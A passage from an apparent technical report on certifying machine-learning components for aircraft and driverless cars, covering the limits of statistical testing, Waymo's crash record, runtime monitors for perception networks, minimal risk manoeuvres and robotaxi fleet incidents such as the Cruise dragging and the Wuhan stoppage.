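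EASA accepts learned components only up to level C. By the same arithmetic, that is close to the point where testing stops being practical, although EASA gave other reasons for the restriction. Failures at level C are "major", with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. An airline with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect the necessary 300,000 hours in one year by running the component without connecting it to the controls. At level B the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the same fleet would need a century.

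### Driverless taxis

Cars are easier to assess than aircraft because human drivers set a much looser benchmark. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or 270 times the aviation limit.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death to show that they match the human death rate. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a study with an 80% chance of confirming this would need 11 billion miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night about 500 years.

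Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages the company publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
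| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even the three crashes in the last row are consistent only with a true reduction of at least about 85%, so any serious error would have to be in the human benchmark.

Waymo's researchers built that benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both of their vehicles. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction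 in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The benchmark still does not adjust for time of day, and it represents the average driver rather than a careful one because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Taxis also drive empty between passengers, when there are fewer people to injure. That cannot explain most of the result, because airbags also deploy in empty cars and the reduction in deployments is just as large.

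Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, reached similar results with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read Waymo's crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Of the 64 crashes that qualified, the taxi was or may have been the main contributor in 10. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and they could not assess its competitors, which publish little or no mileage data.

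Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas would have had only about one over that distance. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six and a fleet with half their rate would have about three, a difference that could easily be chance. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a statistical test of deaths, and does not publish them as a separate category.

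*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is still right about deaths, but there is now enough data to answer the question for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates.

Waymo's record does not show what a developer can demonstrate before deployment, because Waymo collected all of it while its cars were already driving among the public. The record also combines many software releases, so it reflects the company's performance over several years better than the newest version's. It is also small by aviation standards. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, less than 0.4% of the 3 billion hours that a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires.

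### Adding what engineers already believe

The 3 ÷ n formula uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more, for example that reviewers have checked every line of a short program. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but its ordinary form requires engineers to first assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such detailed beliefs.

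Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues at City, University of London developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires much less. Engineers state only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the program has no dangerous fault. The method then considers every set of detailed beliefs consistent with this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the goal is 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the worst case, if the program does have a fault, its failure rate is just above the limit, where a test is least likely to reveal it. If θ is the engineers' confidence before the test that there is no fault, their confidence after n failure-free hours is:

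θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−n ÷ 10⁹)]

| Confidence before the test that there is no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 billion |
| 90% | 750 million |
| 94% | 190 million |
| 95% | None |

Starting with 50% confidence saves almost no testing, and starting with 95% makes the test unnecessary because the engineers have already assumed what it was meant to show. The method works better for estimating the chance of a dangerous failure in the next hour. If the engineers start with 90% confidence, 39 million failure-free hours are enough to put that chance at 10⁻⁹ or less, though this is still more than three times Waymo's total.

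The conclusion then depends on what justifies the 90% confidence. For a short conventional program, engineers can point to a proof, a review and the history of similar programs. It is hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure that a large neural network has no dangerous fault, when the runway detector in the earlier example got 10 of 10,000 test images badly wrong. The claim is more believable for a simple monitor for the network, which supports the case for keeping AI outside the safety function.

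### Simulation and proof

Simulators make 3 billion hours of testing feasible. Ten thousand computers, each running a simulation at 100 times real speed, would finish in about four months. Butler and Finelli found that even the strictest targets become testable when a system acts rarely and each test is quick. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours would take 1.3 years. They warned that someone also has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than running the program.

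The resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. Suppose that once in 10 million hours a real car meets something the simulator's designers left out, such as a lorry on its side with a mirror-like roof, and that the AI fails to brake in one in ten of these encounters. These failures alone would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit, and no amount of simulated driving would reveal them.

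Developers can reduce this problem by simulating real events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The situations were real, so the result is better evidence than success in invented ones. But the test covers only crashes that human drivers got into, and an AI may also fail where people almost never do, such as on a clear road in daylight.

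A formal proof avoids the counting problem because it covers every input, including those no tester would think of. Its weak point is the specification. The proof for the monitor in Perception Simplex, for example, holds only while the lidar works as the proof assumes. A prover can sometimes show that slightly brightening an image will not change a camera network's output, but it cannot show that the network detects every pedestrian, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain one.

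### Two channels that fail together

Two imperfect channels could in principle meet a target that neither could meet alone. If an AI and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could test each for 300,000 hours and multiply their hourly failure probabilities.

However, testing cannot establish independence at these rates. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely contain no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the joint failure rate was 1,000 times lower than it is. To be sure of the rate, they would have to measure joint failures directly, and the 3 ÷ n formula would apply again.

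In 1986, Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, failing on 0.07% of the inputs on average. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with at most about 170 if their failures had been independent.

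One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two channels fails in a tenth of those and in no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations, so independence would predict a joint failure once in a million. The actual rate is once in 10,000, even if neither channel influences the other, so adding the second channel cuts failures tenfold rather than a thousandfold. This agrees with the broader evidence that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review in *Modelling software design diversity*: separately developed versions can be expected to bring some improvement over a single version, but experts disagree about how much.

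In this experiment, and in any repetition with AI, researchers can count joint failures only if the programs fail fairly often. Such experiments can therefore disprove that failures are independent, as this one did, but can never confirm it for systems as reliable as an airliner's controls.

AI models appear to share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared several hundred language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models are now old, and exam questions are not safety functions, but the result is a reason not to multiply the error rates when one language model checks another. A lidar monitor with a conventional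 algorithm has less in common with a camera-based neural network than two language models have with each other.

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way to use two channels without assuming that they fail independently. The second channel must be simple enough that it may have no faults at all. If the first channel is an AI that fails in one emergency in 10,000, and the second is a monitor with a 1% chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail in a given emergency is at most one in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the monitor contains a fault does not depend on which emergency arises. But the 1% is again a judgement, and one mistaken requirement could make both numbers too optimistic.

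### Evidence that would settle the question

Anyone who wants to certify learned components needs to show that evidence gathered before a release predicts how the system performs afterward. A developer could publish the failure rate it expects for each software version, leave that version unchanged, and compare the forecast with the version's record in service. Waymo's taxis have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so 20 million miles with one version would produce about 13, enough to detect a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two. If such forecasts proved accurate for many versions and several companies, engineers would have a basis for the prior beliefs that conservative Bayesian inference requires. Repeated failures of kinds that developers had ruled out would greatly strengthen the case for keeping AI outside the safety function.

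Supporters of a separate monitor need evidence of how often the AI and the monitor fail together. If the AI fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the limit for the whole system is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the monitor may miss at most one in 10,000 of the AI's failures. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 AI failures without a miss, which would take 3 billion hours to occur in normal use. Engineers would have to cause failures deliberately, for instance by feeding the AI corrupted images, and then show that these failures resemble the ones that occur in normal use.

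## Can a monitor detect an AI failure in time?

Meeting the aviation limit could require a monitor that misses only one AI failure in 10,000. In experiments, monitors for camera networks miss far more than that, often more than half. They also raise false alarms, and some alarms come too late to be useful.

### What a monitor can check

A camera image has no simple limit like the one that triggers a pressure trip, so engineers check for signs that the network's output may be wrong. The table gives examples for a network that finds the runway during a landing.

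| What the monitor checks | Example | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD) | The aircraft's position and angle, from GPS and motion sensors | Errors in permitted conditions |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | The brightness of the image | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| The network's own uncertainty | Its confidence score, or the activity inside it | Confident errors |
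| Whether the output is plausible | A runway that jumps between frames | Steady, believable errors, such as a taxiway taken for the runway |
| Whether another sensor or model agrees | A runway position calculated from GPS | Errors that both share |

ODD checks are the easiest to verify because they are usually simple rules about measured quantities. Checks for unfamiliar inputs are less direct, since an unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks outlined organs and tumours well in some unfamiliar scans and failed on some familiar ones.

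Comparing two models can reveal an error only if the models make different mistakes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor for automated vehicles that flags disagreements between different perception models. The monitor detected inconsistencies in a first trial, but the researchers evaluated it only qualitatively and had not yet tested the automatic switch to a fallback.

Each check misses something, so engineers combine them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the comparison with training data as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the context, the flow of data, the model and its outputs.

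### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much such a combination helps. They trained a small network to find runways, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or outlined it too inaccurately. By this strict measure, the network got 20.2% of the test images wrong.

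The researchers sorted monitors by the risk each one addresses and built one of each type. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a permitted approach path. The training-data monitor compared four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images. The third monitor compared activity near the network's output with the activity seen during correct detections in training. It was meant to find inputs the network could not handle, whether or not they resembled the training images.

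The table gives the results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
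| Internal activity | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Only the internal-activity monitor was clearly better than random rejection.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject an approach outside the permitted path even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, and judged each image separately. They conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

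They then tested the training-data and internal-activity monitors on images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. The training-data monitor caught every error in heavily defocused images, but only because it rejected every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and this monitor caught only about one in six of those errors.

The internal-activity monitor caught a fifth of the errors in the original test and a third of those in the brightest images. Under heavy noise, though, the network was wrong on 82% of the images and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors are more sensitive to whatever disturbs the network because they depend on it.

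### Checking the output against a rule

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025), a driving study, reports a much higher detection rate. It presents FAME, a method that turns a safety requirement into a precise formula about how measurements may change over time. Software then generates a monitor from the formula. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the processor time that the pedestrian detector used.

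Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres in front of the car with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang tested the system in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones that included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the monitor's true detection rate in such conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

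A bigger limitation is that Yang and Wang defined a failure by the same rule the monitor checks. The 93.5% therefore mainly measures how well the monitor detects breaches of its own rule, and some of those breaches may have posed little danger. In one run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence dropped for three frames, but the detector never lost the pedestrian completely.

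In both runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can apply that rule because it has the true label of every object, but a car on the road would need another way to get those labels.

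The monitor can detect when a pedestrian it has already tracked disappears, as happened in a run where glare blinded the camera for 12 frames. This check doesn't work if the detector misses the pedestrian from the start.

FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% per run. If each run represented a minute of driving, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour.

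### When most alarms are false

Even a low false alarm rate can be a serious problem when real errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames. In a million frames, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 errors. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 frames, or about 105 for each error it catches.

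At ten frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every ten seconds. If the fallback stopped the car each time, the car would be useless. The owner would probably disable the monitor, as plant operators bypass a trip that goes off too often.

Engineers can reduce false stops by requiring alarms in several frames. The table assumes that the monitor's mistakes in different frames are independent and that each dangerous error lasts for as many frames as the rule examines.

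| Alarms needed to stop the car | Dangerous errors caught | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 360 an hour |
| Two in a row | 90% | 3.6 an hour |
| Three in a row | 86% | One in 28 hours |
| Three out of four | 99% | One in 9 hours |
| Four in a row | 81% | One in 2,800 hours |

Requiring three alarms out of four catches more errors than stopping after a single alarm, and cuts false stops by a factor of more than 3,000. If every error lasts four frames, true stops outnumber false ones by about eight to one under this rule.

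This improvement largely disappears if the mistakes are correlated. Suppose a wet road or a shadow causes the false alarms, so that after one false alarm the next frame produces another 90% of the time. The monitor still raises false alarms on 1% of frames overall, but the rule requiring three in a row now produces about 29 false stops an hour instead of one in 28 hours. Missed errors can also persist across frames, as the runway detector's errors did in low sun. A reading from a different kind of sensor would help more than repeated readings from the same one.

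Waiting for more frames also uses up braking distance. Three extra frames take 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres. In the earlier braking example, that would raise the threshold from 23.25 to 27.75 metres.

Some monitors give enough warning. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests one for a vehicle controller that plans its movements within safety constraints. When the system acted on the alarms, it avoided the collision in 82 of 85 cases. The monitor's main warning signal still worked well when the researchers changed the tyre friction, the vehicle's mass or the available braking force without adjusting the alarm thresholds. Heavy sensor corruption weakened that signal, but a second signal then gave the only warning in many more scenarios. The 82 avoided collisions show that the alarms were useful, but they don't measure how many collisions happen without an alarm.

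### What organisations monitor

Much of the monitoring that organisations describe is for problems that develop more slowly than an imminent collision between a car and a pedestrian. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 sources on machine learning in use, excluding large language models. Of these, 100 were formal academic publications and 36 were "grey literature", such as company blogs, tool documentation and preprints.

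Declining model performance was cited as a reason for monitoring in 28% of the grey literature and 13% of the academic literature. Safety violations were cited in 8% of the grey literature and 17% of the academic literature. Changes in the input data and operational measures such as response time were more common monitoring targets in the grey literature. Only one of the 136 sources listed preventing alert fatigue as a goal, although false alarms can make a monitor unusable.

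These figures are indirect evidence of what organisations do, because companies may not publish their safety monitoring. Also, about a third of the grey literature is preprints, many of which may come from universities. Still, the tools and practices the grey literature describes are mostly suited to tracking a model's average performance.

To measure accuracy, an organisation has to compare the model's outputs with correct answers, which it often does not have while the model is running. Many organisations therefore watch for changes in the inputs or outputs, but Naveed and colleagues note that such changes do not always affect performance. Averages over many predictions can reveal a slow decline, such as one in a medical AI system after release, but they cannot make a car brake for a pedestrian it has just failed to detect.

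### Does the monitor share the model's blind spots?

Optimists argue that a monitor only has to catch errors that could lead to the hazard, not recognise everything unfamiliar. For example, a car's monitor can ignore a new style of shop sign as long as it catches cases where the detector misses a person.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor on this principle. They trained it on images labelled by whether an object detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a second network, which other researchers had trained on a broad range of images. If the two representations differ too much, the monitor rejects the image.

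Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. With the monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. General-purpose monitors for unfamiliar inputs reached only about 65%, so training the monitor on the errors that matter made a large difference. The rejected images still need a fallback, since the monitor does not find the people the detector missed. The monitor is a second network that also takes time to run, and checking only every few frames to save computing would delay the alarm.

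Sceptics reply that a monitor often lacks the information it needs because it depends on the model it checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The network learns only what separates the two, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. Its confidence concerns the choice between cat and dog, not whether the image shows either.

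In tests of 14 image classifiers, monitors based on the classifiers' output scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when they accepted 95% of familiar ones. Detection improved only slowly as the models got larger. Some familiar and unfamiliar images produced such similar internal activity that even a classifier trained on examples of both could not fully separate them. Training a model to be uncertain about selected unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of the familiar images.

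A network's confidence can be misleading on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 monitors on 14 datasets. The standard confidence score averaged 53% at detecting images from outside the training data but fairly similar to it, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing. When a network that identified surgical instruments labelled one a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from a different kind of operation. The best monitor had an average detection score of 96%, but its developers had tuned it with examples of unfamiliar data, and it still had trouble detecting images with moderate surgical smoke.

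A monitor that scores each detection from an object detector cannot flag an object that the detector missed. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a detector trained on driving scenes reported nothing in up to 59% of the images in one existing test set of unfamiliar objects. In their own benchmark, the detectors and monitors together correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled the training categories and 3% to 9% of very different ones.

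It is fair to criticize the benchmarks on the grounds that many of these objects pose no danger, and that a car need not know an animal is unfamiliar as long as it brakes. But this criticism does not apply to an animal on the road that the detector has ignored.

The sceptics' argument is strongest against confidence scores and weaker against monitors that use more of the network's internal activity. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain that a confidence score discards information that the network's internal features still contain. Their feature-based monitor matched or improved on the standard confidence score in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions, so some of the missing information is recoverable. But beating a weak score is much easier than catching all but one in 10,000 dangerous errors.

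Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor also became less effective in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found in accepted images only from 66.1% to 71.4%, which reduced the share missed by 16%, compared with 57% on familiar images. This result favours the sceptics, because the second network did not fully compensate for the detector's weakness in bad weather.

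A more decisive test would fix the monitor and its thresholds, then expose the car to conditions its developers had not used, such as the first snow in a new city. Researchers would count only errors that would cause a collision without a fallback. They would measure how many the monitor catches early enough to brake, and how many false stops it causes per hour. If the monitor's detection rate stayed high while the detector's error rate rose, the optimists would have good evidence that a monitor can focus on the hazard. If both got worse, the sceptics would be right that the monitor and detector share blind spots.

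Researchers could also run a lidar monitor on the same failures. If it caught the errors that monitors based on the camera network missed, engineers could fix the problem by giving the monitor its own sensor. If it missed them too, a better camera monitor would probably not be enough, and the car would have to avoid those conditions or drive slowly enough to stop without relying on an alarm.

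## Is there a safe state, and who can reach it?

Even when a monitor detects an AI failure in time, something else has to take control. In an automated car, that is usually a program that stops the vehicle or a person who takes over the driving. Unlike an airliner, a car can stop at almost any moment, so designers have tended to treat standing still as its safe state. Incidents since 2023 show that whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and how many other cars stop at the same time. A person can keep driving instead, but people are often slow to take over and get little practice when a machine normally does the work.

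### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines this as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car reaches this state through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. ISO (2024) distinguishes two basic types of manoeuvre, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the road shoulder.

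The condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, and is not necessarily safe, as *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) points out. In a narrow tunnel, that state could still be dangerous.

"Available" is also ambiguous. Stanford CIS (2022), a centre for internet law, distinguishes the condition a car can reach, given the limits of its driving system, from the condition people should expect it to reach. Suppose a car's right-hand cameras fail on a road with an empty shoulder. The car can no longer check the shoulder, so it stops in its lane. That is the attainable condition but not the expected one, because the shoulder was empty and the car's wheels and brakes still worked. If regulators accept the attainable condition, a less capable driving system has to meet a lower standard.

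*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of conditions to match different kinds of damage. A car that has lost one of two power supplies might drive slowly to the next exit, while one that has lost its forward sensors might have to stop where it is.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

An automated lane-keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver must stay seated and ready to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows such systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

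When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The car must then stay where it is until a person moves it.

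The system must also check for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement. A driver who faints just after the last of these signs may count as available for another 30 seconds. The table shows this case at a constant 130 km/h.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The system still counts the driver as available | Up to 30 seconds | 1,083 metres |
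| It warns the driver to show signs of attention | Up to 15 seconds | 542 metres |
| It demands that the driver take over | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| It brakes at 4 m/s² | 9 seconds | 163 metres |

The car could therefore travel more than 2 kilometres in just over a minute before it stops. This is acceptable only if the automated system keeps driving well for the whole minute. The fallback depends on the controller it is supposed to replace, which is reasonable when the driver has fainted but not when the controller has failed. For severe failures, the UN lets the manoeuvre begin at once and accepts that a damaged system may no longer meet all the requirements.

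The car must stop in the place that minimises risk as far as the circumstances allow. If it cannot change lanes by itself, it stops in its own lane, which may be the fast lane of a motorway. Stopping there is much more dangerous than stopping on a street with a 30 km/h limit. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 metres to stop from 130 km/h, compared with 18 metres from 30 km/h.

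### The 2026 rules for driverless cars

Regulation 157 is written for cars with a driver. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for cars without one (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel technical regulation for countries that do not use UN type approval.

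The new rules cover systems whether or not they need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if the fallback user is missing or does not respond.

The rules set out when a car must reach the condition, but not how it must do so or what the end state must be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed official guidance. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space, and manufacturers have to justify their choice. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments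 introduced in the draft*.

This flexibility can hide unsafe stops. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE noted that the text required no report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the note). A company could therefore record a fallback as successful even if the car had stopped across tram tracks.

### The Cruise robotaxi

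On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was supposed to keep the car still after the kind of impact that had occurred, but to move it out of the lane after a side impact. One camera had the woman's legs in view until the car finally stopped, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

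*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes the dragging in a survey of incidents that involved stopping, but here the stop itself was right and the harm came from the attempt to reach a better stopping place. Clearing the lane could be right after a minor crash on a fast road, where another vehicle might hit the stationary car. The choice depends on whether anyone is under or beside the car, which its sensors were poorly suited to detect.

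Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. The UN's lane-keeping rule offers similar protection by barring a car from leaving its final stopping place without a person's input. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to give that input, so a remote employee or someone who travels to the car has to decide.

### When a whole fleet stops

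On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

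A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car separately.

Waymo suspended the service and had its cars park. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was much smaller. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but the cars will also cross more junctions without a human check when traffic is unusually disorderly. The 7,000 crossings do not show how well this will work, because Waymo did not publish how many cars stalled or how many crossings a remote employee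 had approved.

Other fleets and other triggers caused similar trouble in 2026.

| Date | Place | Trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Wuhan, China | A "system failure" | At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped, some on an expressway |
| 4 July | San Francisco | Heavy traffic after fireworks | Dozens of Waymo taxis got stuck, and some ran out of charge |
| 18 November | San Francisco Bay Area | Flooded streets | Waymo taxis blocked traffic, and the company suspended the service |

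The Wuhan stoppage was the largest. Police received reports of cars stopped in the middle of the road and unable to move, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, as GDN Online reported. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions.

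The cause was still under investigation when these reports appeared. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car cited a "network issue", and that a professor at Tongji University thought a communication failure was the most likely explanation. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quotes analysts who suspected that the fault had activated a "safe stop" whose designers had not allowed for so many cars stopping together.

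Independent faults could not have stopped so many cars at once. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis breaks down once in 1,000 hours and blocks the road for half an hour. An average of 0.5 cars would be blocking a road at any moment, and the chance of 100 doing so at once would be practically zero. The cars in a fleet share software, a network and often the same weather, much as two pressure trips share a maintenance crew. A safety analysis of one car would therefore miss the event.

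The July incident raises the separate problem of how long the stopped state lasts. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars that lost power and needed towing. Popa (2026) adds in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that a car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A car without power cannot move out of an ambulance's way, even if a remote employee has approved the move.

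In November, Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before suspending service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Taking cars off the road early is a promising fallback for a fleet because the cars can still drive to a depot, but it depends on a forecast, and a power cut usually comes without one.

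Even one car can do serious harm by stopping in the wrong place. Tandon and colleagues describe a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that stopped in the road near a mass shooting in 2026 and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car by hand. Their survey relies on publicly reported incidents, so it cannot show how often stops cause harm, and it leaves out stops that prevented a crash. But it does show that a car's crash record leaves out part of the risk, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is blocked.

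Whether a state is safe depends on the system's surroundings. The AI Act requires providers, where appropriate, to let people stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but no general rule can define that state. For a taxi fleet, the designers have to consider how many vehicles may need to stop at once and whether the streets have room for them.

### An automatic landing

On the day of the San Francisco power cut, Garmin's Autoland, an automatic emergency fallback for light aircraft, worked in a small passenger aircraft over Colorado. Autoland chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, and then lands and stops the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when the pilot seems unable to fly.

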